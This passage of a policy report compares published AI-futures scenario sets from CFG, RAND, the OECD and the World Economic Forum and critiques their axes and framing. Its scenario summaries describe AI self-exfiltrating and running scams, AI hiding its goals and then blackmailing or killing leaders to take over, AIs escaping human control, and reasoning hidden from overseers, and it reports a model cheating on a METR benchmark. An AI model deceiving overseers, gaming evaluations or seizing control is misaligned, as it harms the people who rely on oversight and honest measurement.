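- AI can't automate AI research and nobody knows how to align very capable systems. CFG considered alignment less critical in these worlds because the AI is weaker.
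- There is a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, but no treaty.
- Powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse.
- The US and China escalate their rivalry even though AI can't automate AI research.

These exclusions leave 42 of the 256 combinations without automated research and 168 of the 256 with it, for a total of 210. The team grouped these by similarity into ten "must-have" stories. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, then commented on the drafts. CFG considered giving each story a probability but decided against it. It doesn't list the values of the nine factors for each finished ending, so readers have to work out from the stories which combinations remained.

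CFG acknowledges that it left out the case where open models do no great harm, "not because it is unlikely", but because it considered futures with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. However, the values printed beside this explanation describe the case CFG wanted to keep. They are "true" for powerful open-weight models and "false" for guardrails, which means that safeguards fail to prevent large-scale misuse.

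This is most likely a slip, but changing "false" to "true" wouldn't fully fix it. CFG defines guardrails only for closed models and biological design tools. It calls misuse large-scale if the misuse kills more than a million people, does more than 100 billion in economic damage or shifts election results by more than 3%. By this definition, a world could have perfect guardrails even if criminals used open models to do all of these things.

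The choice resembles the British decision to leave favourable futures out of the first edition, and it has a similar weakness. To a government considering a ban on open-weight models, the ban would look sensible in every future where people use these models to do terrible damage. But it would do harm in a future where hospitals could otherwise have run a free model on their own computers, kept their patients' data private and harmed nobody. People dispute whether open models can spread widely without a disaster, but CFG did not reject the idea as implausible. It also recommends pairing openness with strong defences, and the combination it excluded is the one in which those defences work.

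CFG's reason for ruling out a front-runner alongside a narrow American lead works only if the front-runner is American. In that case, a company a year ahead of everybody would give America a lead of at least a year. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead, the best American developer would be behind, and so would meet the definition of a narrow lead, "less than 1 year ahead". Read literally, the exclusion removes every front-runner from outside the US unless there is a treaty. CFG may not have intended this, because its explanation describes the narrow lead as one of at least a year, the reverse of its definition. Either way, none of the ten endings has a Chinese developer far in front.

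### Why adoption disappeared

CFG kept nine factors. It dropped ten others that it classed as causes of those nine, including a public backlash, a global economic crisis and a Chinese move against Taiwan. It also dropped three that it classed as consequences: a rise in American unemployment of at least five percentage points, AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence, and "quick AI uptake" (more than a billion people using AI every week).

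CFG reasoned that the number of users depends heavily on how capable AI is, who develops it, how well it is aligned and how fiercely developers compete. For example, developers in an arms race would probably delay selling it. If these factors fully determined the number of users, a separate factor for adoption would double the number of combinations without adding any information.

They don't settle it. In Plateau, firms take years to build AI into complicated work because they have to customise it, check its security and train their staff, and none of the nine factors covers that. CFG also applied its rule unevenly. It writes that large-scale misuse could affect the chance of a treaty or an arms race, which makes both partly consequences of the guardrails, yet it kept both. A billion weekly users would be a poor measure of adoption anyway, because a billion people could ask chatbots for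 recipes while their hospitals and tax offices carried on as before.

Two of the ten endings still combine very capable AI with limited use. In Unstable pause, the best systems run only in classified government clusters, and in Multipolar world, governments restrict commercial AI so severely that markets crash. In both, states keep the technology from people who want it. No ending describes excellent AI that is on sale but that most organisations are slow to adopt.

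### The ten endings

Whether CFG's endings come in good and bad versions depends on the scenario:

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending | How they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter: AI stops improving much and becomes a cheap everyday tool | Decentralised mayhem: AI improves, and criminals use open models | Good or bad, with a structural cause |
| Big AI | The agent economy: Europe has its own competitive AI | Silicon blackmail: Europe depends on American companies | Structure |
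| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: researchers solve alignment and countries sign a treaty | Unstable pause: alignment lags and rivalry returns | Good or bad |
| Arms race | Hot war: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar world: a blockade ends in an uneasy truce | War or no war, with neither ending good |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: AI runs the world, mostly to people's benefit | Loss of control: AI was only pretending to be aligned | Good or bad |

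The two Plateau endings branch on a factual question, whether training a model with far more computing power works. In 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI trains a model with five times as much computing power as any public one. In A bright winter, the model is a disappointment. Share prices collapse, but people get time to adapt and doctors learn to check AI's advice. In Decentralised mayhem, the training works, and four months later a rival, OmniAI, releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, with built-in safeguards against malicious retraining. The safeguards hold at first, and developers and hobbyists find many good uses for the model. In December, a research collective removes the safeguards without making the model any worse, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

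So the good ending has weaker AI than the bad one. At one point the story has a powerful model and working safeguards, but it doesn't end that way. CFG had decided to leave out this third combination.

The Big AI endings are the most useful pair for planning. In both, the US government restricts large open-weight models. In The agent economy, a European company called NimbusAI trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster, and only one of the five big American companies leaves the EU. In Silicon blackmail, the US government also claims that its order applies abroad, and Europe has nothing to fall back on. Two of the five companies suspend their European operations, while the other three lobby against EU rules and hint that they might do the same. When Brussels refuses to give in, American firms begin pausing their services.

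In Silicon blackmail, US growth rises by a percentage point and financial markets outside the EU soar. An American shareholder and a European official would therefore disagree about whether the outcome was bad, even if they agreed on what happened. The scenario's name reflects the European view. The agent economy also has drawbacks, since many office workers struggle to find a place in it. A European government can compare the scenarios to learn what it would need to build, and by when.

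The agent economy also nearly breaks CFG's rule about open models. The EU requires publicly funded models to be open. By late 2028 people can switch to open agents that are only slightly worse than the American ones, and nobody uses the open agents to cause a catastrophe.

The two endings of Diplomacy are closer to the usual pairing of a hopeful future and a frightening one. In late 2027, FrontierAI's agent Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company shuts it down. The incident frightens governments into working together. By early 2029 the US and China have agreed not to let companies release more capable models to the public, though both countries keep developing them in private. In Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems and find a reliable way to align them. A treaty follows that requires licences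 for developers, inspections and a 25% tax on AI. A few licensed companies dominate the market and some regions lose jobs, but global growth reaches 7% a year. In Unstable pause, AI systems stop reasoning in text that people can read, alignment research falls behind, and by 2031 both countries are using powerful research agents in secret facilities.

The better ending therefore has both alignment and a treaty, and the worse one has neither. This pairing is partly plausible, because countries can agree on a safety standard more easily once one exists. But a treaty would matter most if nobody had solved alignment, and CFG has no ending in which a broad treaty holds in that case.

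Arms race helps show the difference between a scenario's valence and its structure. CFG's team at first assumed that state-backed competition would end in open conflict. Some of the experts thought that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The two endings came from a disagreement about how states behave rather than a wish to balance a dark story with a bright one, though nearly everyone would still prefer the standoff. In Hot war, automated command systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, both sides attack data centres, and the US threatens a nuclear response. In Multipolar world, a blockade of Taiwan brings the US and China close to nuclear war. They then pause some military AI programmes and let outside auditors into data centres and chip factories, but people live under constant threat and many stop investing in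 their careers.

An axis that runs from war to no war is therefore loaded, but an optimist would be unlikely to choose either ending. The two scenarios are useful because they call for different preparations. A defence ministry expecting Hot war would protect its data centres and keep people in its chain of command, while one expecting Multipolar world would train inspectors and work on chips that record what they are used for.

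Take-off, by contrast, splits in almost the same way as *AI 2027*, whose co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's advisers. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations, and people merely approve the systems' recommendations. In The cognitive revolution, the systems mostly act in people's interest, although some divert resources to mathematical problems they have come to care about. Most countries introduce a basic income. In Loss of control, the systems have been hiding conflicting goals. In 2032 they assassinate or blackmail leaders around the world, then build a joint successor called Descendent, much as two misaligned systems build Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. By 2196, only 220 million people are left, living comfortably in enclosed zones.

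People have given up control in both endings. They fare better in one only by luck, since nothing they do between 2030 and 2032 makes the difference. A policymaker can learn from the long story before the split, which covers hidden models, ignored warnings and a nearly successful bioterrorist attack, but the endings are little help for planning.

### RAND's eight futures

RAND's set includes the single dominant developer missing from CFG's. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, assume that someone can build AGI. They looked for the futures with the largest consequences instead of the most likely ones, and revised their drafts after interviewing 26 experts. One axis is whether several actors develop AGI or one leads. The other is who gains power:

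| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| **The US gains** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: the US and its allies adopt AGI fastest and keep chips from their rivals | The New '90s: the US government controls AGI, and other countries are more than a year behind |
| **US adversaries gain** | Cold War 2: China draws level, and both countries arm themselves with AI | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI suits authoritarian states, and China spreads its systems abroad |
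| **Both lose power** | The Wild Frontier: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all have it | The AGI Coup: AI systems work together and escape human control |
| **Development halts** | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears falling behind for good and risks war |

Good and bad outcomes for the US therefore occur at both ends of the centralisation axis, as do outcomes that are bad for every government. This is partly because RAND set out to write a scenario for every combination of centralisation and outcome. But RAND also lists the assumptions each scenario needs, and these show that a favourable result depends on more than the number of developers.

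The two American successes are a good example. In the coalition scenario, AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so the US can let companies, universities and allies use it widely. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes control of it. Both scenarios also assume that developers can align AI. If they can't, a centralised world turns into The AGI Coup, and a decentralised one turns into The Wild Frontier if AGI is also cheap to build.

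Pavel and colleagues nevertheless call the degree of centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. This is too strong if it means that centralisation decides who wins, because their eight scenarios show every result both with and without it. It is more plausible that centralisation affects which dangers a country has to prepare for, such as many small attackers if development is decentralised or a single overwhelming rival if it is centralised. The US can also influence centralisation, for instance through export controls on chips or decisions about research funding. Pavel and colleagues say that the two axes are "not fully independent", since cheaper training makes it harder for one country to dominate.

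Some of the scenarios don't fit their columns. The AGI Coup is supposed to have one leading actor, but it features several companies racing each other, and the race makes them careless. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by using AI more widely, through surveillance, industrial robots and infrastructure deals, and because an honest AI adviser could tell a dictator what frightened officials won't. This could happen just as well if ten countries had developed AGI, since the scenario is about adoption and types of government. It does, however, describe a dominant China, which CFG's method excluded.

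Mushroom Cloud Computing also casts doubt on CFG's assumption that the US and China wouldn't escalate their rivalry until AI could automate AI research. Pavel and colleagues argue that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could cause a conflict whatever the technology can do. They compare China's position in the scenario to Japan's in 1941, when its government chose war over decline under American economic sanctions. The comparison is imperfect, as they point out, because China has nuclear weapons and trades heavily with the rest of the world, but governments have often acted on fears of what a rival would soon have.

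### Whose gain counts as good?

RAND's scenarios started out closer to a choice between good and bad. The drafts shown to the experts grouped them under "Governance Wins", which covered a new renaissance and a halt to AGI, and "Governance Loses", which covered rule by AI, domination by one country or alliance, and anarchy. The experts were generally unwilling to describe the future as the US simply winning or losing, and they expected changes with very mixed effects. They also repeatedly named centralisation as something that would matter. The final version arranges the scenarios along a structural axis instead of by whether governance wins or loses, which suggests that asking outsiders can help.

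The other axis still reflects a point of view. Like the size of the American lead in Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, it is neutral by the usual test, but most of RAND's readers are on one side. RAND counts Cold War 2 as a gain for America's adversaries because the US starts out ahead, even though the two countries end up roughly equal.

Whether a scenario seems favourable can depend on where the reader lives, as Europe's position shows. In The New '90s, one of RAND's two favourable futures, the US controls the most advanced AI and decides which other countries may use it. In Silicon blackmail, one of CFG's unfavourable ones, American companies control the best AI and threaten to withdraw it from Europe. The AI is more powerful in RAND's scenario, and a government is in charge instead of five companies, but Europe depends on the US in both. RAND and CFG have since studied the problem together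 from the European side. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), their joint study published by RAND Europe (2025), examines whether Europe is adequately prepared. Two of CFG's scenario authors contributed to it.

RAND's scenarios also leave out the possibility that a country gains power while many of its people lose out. In the two scenarios where America succeeds, it copes well with the disruption AGI causes at home, and in Authoritarian Advantage it suffers unemployment, disinformation and unrest. No scenario has a dominant America with mass unemployment or a government that uses AGI against its own citizens. Several of the experts had worried about outcomes like these, warning that power concentrated in a few states or companies could threaten democracy, and nearly all of them doubted that society could absorb the changes even if AI was aligned.

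CFG similarly warns in its commentary on the scenarios that someone could build an AI workforce with a single loyalty, which might make coups possible even in established democracies. Yet none of CFG's ten endings includes such a coup, and in RAND's AGI Coup, AI systems seize power rather than a president or chief executive doing so.

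## Scenarios built on the pace of progress: the OECD and the World Economic Forum

CFG and RAND both asked who controls AI. Two sets of scenarios from early 2026 start instead from the speed of progress and have no axis for control. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only how capable AI becomes. It is a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly rich member countries. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with the skills of the workforce. The Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, writes mainly for companies. The OECD's scenarios contain almost no judgement of good and bad, while the Forum's grid has a better and a worse future at each speed.

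### Four speeds

The four OECD scenarios describe the most advanced AI systems of 2030. In Progress Stalls, these systems closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do tasks that would take a person hours, but they make things up and need detailed instructions. In Progress Slows, they are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, they carry out many month-long professional projects on a computer, within limits that people set. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities, though most robots still lag behind human workers.

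Each scenario has a historical precedent. The speed of airliners rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster.

Hobbs and colleagues define the scenarios with nine indicators that the OECD developed to compare AI with people. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level:

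| Ability | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Checking its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
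| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Software task AI completes half the time** | 4 hours (Progress Stalls) | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

The last row is calculated from METR's findings that AI could complete 137-minute software tasks about half the time, and that this task length doubled every seven months. Progress Stalls assumes one more doubling, to about four and a half hours. Progress Continues assumes eight by mid-2030, which gives 137 × 2^8 = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so only four or five occur by then.

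In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting with 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on. The total can never exceed 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), so the curve would reach tasks of any length by about 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one-month tasks because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took 3% less.

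The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which is a full calendar month, including nights and weekends. A 24-day task is therefore about 585 hours of work, or more than three months for someone who works 40 hours a week.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their four scenarios. They conclude that the evidence they collected up to October 2025 can't rule out any of them. But the nine experts they interviewed expected outcomes that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some also thought superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would reach human level in the coming decades. Readers who see four scenarios of equal length may assume they are equally likely, which isn't what the experts said.

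### What one axis gains and loses

The capability axis is neutral, and the scenario names describe only speed. Someone who wants AI to take over most work and someone who wants to ban it could agree on every score in the table and still hope for different scenarios. The paper does show faint signs of approval, however. "Progress" is a flattering word for growing capability, and the tables of variations colour higher scores green and lower ones red, which makes superintelligence entirely green.

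Not labelling the scenarios good or bad also keeps the argument focused on evidence. The paper gives reasons for and against the plausibility of each scenario. The case against Progress Accelerates, for example, includes a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, which the paper compares with two other sets of trials that found gains of 26% and 30%. The OECD says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

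The four main scenarios vary only the pace of progress, but they still bundle nine abilities together by assuming that these keep advancing at roughly their current rates relative to one another. Eight variations relax this assumption. In Forgetful AI, systems become creative and good at checking their own work, but can't retain what they learn on the job. In Digital-Only AI, they excel at computer work but remain clumsy at everything else. Nine indicators with five levels each allow 5^9, or nearly two million, profiles, so twelve scenarios are a small sample. Still, the variations are more useful to a planner than a few more scenarios with different rates of progress would be, since a hospital, for example, would buy very different things under Forgetful AI than under Digital-Only AI.

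The paper mentions ownership only as something that could speed up or slow down progress. It treats adoption similarly, noting that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption and falling public acceptance, but it doesn't describe what that would be like. It also doesn't say who receives the gains. On the OECD's axis, the British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would be the same future, although unemployment stays stable in only one of them.

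The scenarios also leave out alignment. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals that they can revise themselves, but the scenario doesn't specify whether anyone intended those goals. Hobbs and colleagues meant the scenarios as a baseline for further analysis, and it is reasonable to settle what AI can do before asking what happens as a result. But a government that reads only the baseline has very little to test a policy against.

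### Where the OECD's experts began

The OECD had started with desirable and undesirable outcomes rather than the pace of progress. Its Expert Group on AI Futures first met in July 2023, with 54 members from at least 21 countries. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), the group would develop scenarios "to determine what desirable and undesirable futures may look like". Members praised the plan to explore both positive and negative futures.

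The OECD records that by its fifth meeting, in June 2024, the group had described such futures and identified 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, partly through a survey of its members. The group then picked the ten most important of each for a report published that November. *AI's potential futures*, the OECD web page that presents the report, has a picture of a fork in the road.

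The OECD sorts AI's possible effects into benefits and risks, and the same subjects appear on both lists. AI could reduce poverty and inequality, improve how people produce and share information, and make institutions more accountable. It could also worsen inequality, spread disinformation on a large scale, and make institutions' decisions impossible to explain. Policymakers need to know what determines which of these outcomes occurs. For inequality, the OECD does name a condition, which is that people share the economic gains widely. That condition would make a good axis for scenarios, but it gets only half a sentence in the list of benefits.

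The earlier work's starting point did, however, bring in much of what the capability scenarios leave out. Excessive concentration of power is one of its ten risks, and preventing it is one of its ten policy priorities. Others include rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, and retraining for workers. The earlier work does not cover how quickly governments would need to act on these priorities. The later paper does address speed, but it has no comparable list of policies.

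Many of the same people worked on both. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the 2026 paper, explained at the group's second meeting how the OECD would use its results to create scenarios, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). The group also reviewed the paper's four scenarios. In June 2024 one member had suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically and the rest stay as they are. For example, language models might become much better but still make things up. Forgetful AI is very close to this idea. At the same meeting, several members complained that people paid too much attention to human-level AI, whether they imagined doom or utopia.

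### The Forum's four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum built a conventional two-by-two grid. One axis is the pace of progress in AI's capability and autonomy, which is either exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, meaning how many workers have the skills that an AI-driven economy needs. The Forum developed the scenarios for 2030 with corporate strategy officers and other experts:

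| Scenario | AI progress | Readiness | Economy | Work and wages | Who controls AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | World growth nears double digits | Workers oversee hundreds of AI agents, and wages plummet in most sectors | Competition from open-source models keeps agents cheap |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Productivity surges and unemployment spikes | Technology does over half of all tasks, and close to 90% in the most exposed sectors | A handful of "state-like companies" |
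| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | Labour productivity grows by more than 1.5% a year | AI mostly assists people, and over 40% of skills change | Unclear, though some countries nationalise AI tools |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Growth is patchy | Routine jobs disappear, and skilled trades gain value | Unclear, though a few leading firms get most of the gains |

For comparison, technology did 22% of business tasks in 2025 and labour productivity was growing by 1.5% a year.

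Readiness is a loaded axis because almost everyone would prefer a workforce with the skills it needs. Each speed of progress therefore has a better and a worse version. The term also implies that workers should adapt to AI, rather than AI to workers. A more neutral axis might have been what people train for, ranging from directing AI to work that AI does badly, such as wiring a house. Electricians do rather well in Stalled Progress, and informed people disagree about which kind of training is better.

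The Forum acknowledges that no standard global measure of AI literacy exists, and its table of indicators gives the starting value as "N/A". Two observers could therefore disagree about which column a country belonged in, and might be tempted to decide by looking at how things turned out.

The scenarios' names are not a very accurate guide to how good each future would be. In Supercharged Progress, many occupations vanish, displacement and worse jobs are common everywhere, and people with AI skills earn a premium nearly twice the 56% of the mid-2020s. In both of the fast scenarios, wages fall and company profit margins rise. An office worker might well prefer the Co-Pilot Economy, where wage gaps narrow slightly among middle- and high-skilled workers, while a shareholder might not mind which of the fast scenarios arrived. Executives seem to expect something similar. In the Forum's survey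 of more than 10,000 of them, 45% thought AI would raise profit margins and 12% thought it would raise wages.

"Stalled Progress" is the most confusing name, because in that scenario AI keeps improving steadily while the economy and society around it stall. In the OECD's "Progress Stalls", AI itself stops improving. A minister given both papers could easily think the two scenarios described the same future.

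When AI advances quickly, the Forum's scenarios also tie workers' readiness to who controls the technology. If workers are ready, open-source competition makes agents cheap. If they aren't, a few companies control the models, computing power and data, and set the price of automation. Readiness could affect control, since a firm without skilled staff may be unable to run an open model and have to rent a finished product. But the Forum doesn't make this argument, and a highly trained workforce could still depend on two suppliers. A country planning to spend heavily on retraining would want to know whether the money would be wasted in that case. The grid doesn't include it, because the fast-progress scenarios pair concentrated control only with an unready workforce. The British scenarios score labour displacement, adoption and access separately.

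### The Forum's other grid

A month earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) had built four scenarios from two variables, geopolitics and the adoption of new technology, including AI. Its scenario names (Digitalized Order, Cautious Stability, Tech-based Survival and Geotech Spheres) are better because they mostly describe what happens in each scenario.

The adoption axis is also closer to neutral than readiness is. If geopolitics is stable, fast adoption brings world growth of over 4% a year, but it also disrupts labour markets and widens the gap between high and low wages. Slow adoption holds growth to between 2% and 3%, but fewer people lose their jobs than many had feared, so reasonable people could choose either. The other axis is loaded, because it runs from a stable, rules-based world to a volatile and conflict-prone one. In Geotech Spheres, the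 future with volatile politics and slow adoption, inflation reaches double digits and wipes out most of the pay rises that scarce workers win.

The adoption axis runs from "slow and concentrated" to "fast and widespread", so it combines speed and breadth. It has no place for a technology that a few giant companies adopt in a year, or for one that takes 20 years to reach every small business. The Forum also put capability and adoption on separate grids, so it has no scenarios that combine the two.

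### What 2026 did to the baselines

When the OECD published its Progress Stalls scenario in February 2026, AI had already passed the level the scenario describes for 2030. The scenario limits AI in 2030 to software tasks of about four hours, while the METR measurement that the British government cites for February 2026 is 12 hours. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI would reach the four-hour level in about half a year if the trend continued.

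Measured progress was also ahead of the accelerating curve. If successive doublings take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months, going from 137 minutes to 12 hours takes more than 15 months, so the curve reaches 12 hours in late 2026 at the earliest.

The measurements have wide margins of error. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks by a third in January, to 228, but had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In June, METR could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three possible results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR ignores those attempts, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR trusts none of them, but even the lowest is well over twice the level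 at which progress was supposed to stall.

AI could still stop improving, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But the plateau would be higher than the one in their Progress Stalls scenario, and an official who plans for that scenario as written is planning for weaker AI than the country already has.

Progress Slows is partly out of date too. Its software tasks of two days, or about 48 hours of work, fall in the middle of the range for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear whether AI has passed them. In mathematics, AI has already passed what the scenario expects by 2030, which is reasoning at the level of a researcher. The OECD paper reports that in 2025 AI solved 20% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared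 that tier saturated. These results don't show how well AI will handle objects or deal with groups of people, where the scenario expects much less.

The Forum's scenarios are harder to check because it gives arrows instead of values for its indicators in 2030. It measures AI capability by the top five models' average score on a test that combines images and text, which was 84.2 out of 100. Even perfect scores would raise that average by less than a fifth, so the measure couldn't distinguish exponential progress from incremental progress.

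The stories are easier to compare with events. Both incremental scenarios include a fall in the value of AI companies in the mid-2020s, and in the Co-Pilot Economy funding for the most advanced AI ventures dries up. By early December 2026 neither had happened. In Supercharged Progress, investment in AI passes $1.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The OECD paper cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would make $736 billion in capital investments in 2025 and 2026, and the companies have since gone well beyond it. Not all of that money is for AI, but the Forum's figure for its most extreme future now looks low. The two incremental scenarios would need a sharp break with current trends, so a company can use them to plan for a crash but not for business as usual.

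## What the scenario sets vary and what they leave out

Six factors recur across the scenarios of governments, think tanks and companies: how fast AI improves, how concentrated its leading developers are, whether people keep AI systems under control, how widely people use them, how many workers they displace, and how far countries cooperate. Few scenario sets cover all six, and the ones that do tend to vary several factors together. A ministry that tests a plan against such a set can't tell which factors the plan depends on.

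A simple test is to treat each factor as high or low and look at two factors at a time, which gives four possible combinations. If only two appear in a set, such as fast progress with wide use and slow progress with little use, the set never separates the two factors. If at least three appear, neither factor fixes the other, and they vary independently. The last column of the table shows the results, which are exact for sets with scores and a matter of judgement for sets with only stories.

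| Set | Purpose | What varies | Kind of axis | Where good and bad enter | Which of the six vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak, five worlds | Thought exercise | Whether AI stalls, transforms civilisation and does good | Neutral, loaded and evaluative | Choice of axis, names | Speed and control |
| Government Office for Science, first edition | Testing British policy | Five scored factors | Neutral and loaded | Selection, with no favourable future | Speed, concentration, control and adoption, except that open access always comes with low safety |
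| Government Office for Science, second edition | Testing British policy | Six scored factors | Three neutral, three loaded | Bundling at the highest capability | Control from all the others, and adoption from displacement |
| Anthropic, 2028 | Arguing for US policy | Size of the American lead | Neutral | Bundling, endings | None |
| AI 2027 | Forecasting | Whether the leading AI is aligned | Loaded | Endings | None |
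| Foresight Institute | Describing hopeful futures | What AI does by itself, and who builds it | Neutral | Selection, with two hopeful futures | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Preparing policymakers | Nine factors, two of them on the chart | Six neutral, three loaded | Selection, bundling, endings | Speed, control and cooperation, with concentration partly so |
| RAND | Preparing US policymakers | Centralisation, and who gains power | Neutral | Wording of the outcomes | Concentration, control and cooperation |
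| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Baseline for later analysis | Capability | Neutral | Hardly anywhere | None, as only speed varies |
| World Economic Forum, jobs | Corporate strategy | Pace of progress, workforce readiness | One neutral, one loaded | Choice of axis, bundling | None, as speed varies only against readiness |
| World Economic Forum, new economy | Corporate strategy | Geopolitics, adoption | One loaded, one neutral | Choice of axis | Adoption and cooperation |

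Anthropic, AI 2027 and the Foresight Institute each present only two scenarios, so each pair can show only two combinations of factors. That is acceptable in a forecast or an argument for a policy, but it makes the pairs poorly suited to working out which factor causes which outcome.

The scenario sets vary control of AI independently more often than any other factor. Only the second British edition varies labour displacement separately, and only from adoption and control. Only the first British edition separates the speed of progress from adoption. No set separates displacement from concentration, so a finance ministry can't use any of them to compare mass unemployment when two AI companies dominate with mass unemployment when there are two hundred.

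### How common the good-or-bad framing is

Ten of the eleven scenario sets, all except AI 2027, vary at least one factor where well-informed people disagree about which direction is better. Only Aaronson and Barak use an axis that runs from good outcomes to bad ones. Taken literally, the complaint that AI futures are always either optimistic or pessimistic is wrong about most of these sets.

Three of CFG's five scenarios split into a better and a worse ending. The Forum's jobs grid has a better and a worse future at each speed. The second British edition gives its most capable AI the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. Short accounts omit some of this structure. For example, Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, presents CFG's scenarios as resting only on the two variables in its chart.

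The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers, has three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast AI improves. It gives a plateau a 5% chance, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 45%, and treats adoption and policy as consequences of that speed. It describes good outcomes separately, under the heading "If done right", with one vision for each of ten areas of life. In the vision for work, people work 10 to 20 hours a week and keep their living standards. The visions aren't tied to any of the three projections, so a reader can't tell whether the short working week needs faster AI, slower AI or just better policy.

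Leaving out adoption also affects the institute's advice. The institute recommends contingency plans for severe job losses only under the accelerated projection. Yet it argues that AI's impact could keep growing after its capabilities plateau, because existing systems would keep spreading. If they spread quickly enough, a government might need those plans even though AI had stopped improving.

To build the four scenarios in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) searched for academic papers, used software to sort the results into six topics, and kept the three they rated highest for both impact and uncertainty: digital education, renewable energy and financial markets. The scenarios are Optimistic Future, Technological Stagnation, Sustainability Focus and Economic Downturn. The first assumes "rapid technological progress and positive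 outcomes across dimensions", and no scenario combines rapid progress with bad results.

The same assumption affects their mathematics. They model economic growth as

E_t = (E₀ + αA + βR) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) + noise,

where A is the level of AI and digital education, R is the level of renewable energy and sustainability, and k sets how fast growth responds. If A and R stay fixed and the top line and k are positive, the bottom line shrinks over time and growth climbs towards a ceiling. Apart from random noise, the formula can't produce a downturn, even though one of the four scenarios is an economic downturn.

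Globaia, whose map of 26 futures uses wellbeing as an axis, also lists eight routes to an AI takeover and 17 speeds of transition, from decades to days. It orders the speeds "from safest to most dangerous", which adds a judgment about risk to a neutral factor. Its chart of experts' estimates of the chance that AI ends badly is more careful, because the markers show which of four questions each expert answered: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, or whether things will simply go very badly. Two experts who both put "doom" at 10% may therefore expect quite different futures.

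*AI National Security Scenarios*, from a project by the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, explores how AI might develop and how that would affect national and global security. The centre's wider initiative aims to reduce global risks from AI, so its interest in threats reflects that aim and is weak evidence of what its contributors thought likely.

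This report has already mentioned four other sets of scenarios: the OECD expert group's early work on desirable and undesirable futures, and Anthropic's scenarios for the difficulty of alignment, the automation of AI research and the US economy. None of Anthropic's three sets is arranged by how good the outcome is.

Of these 19 sets, six fit the complaint reasonably well: Aaronson and Barak's worlds, Anthropic's pair for 2028, AI 2027, the OECD group's early work, Globaia's map, and Costa and Aparicio's scenarios. So good-or-bad framing is common, but it isn't the usual way to build a detailed set.

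### Counting the gaps in the British scenarios

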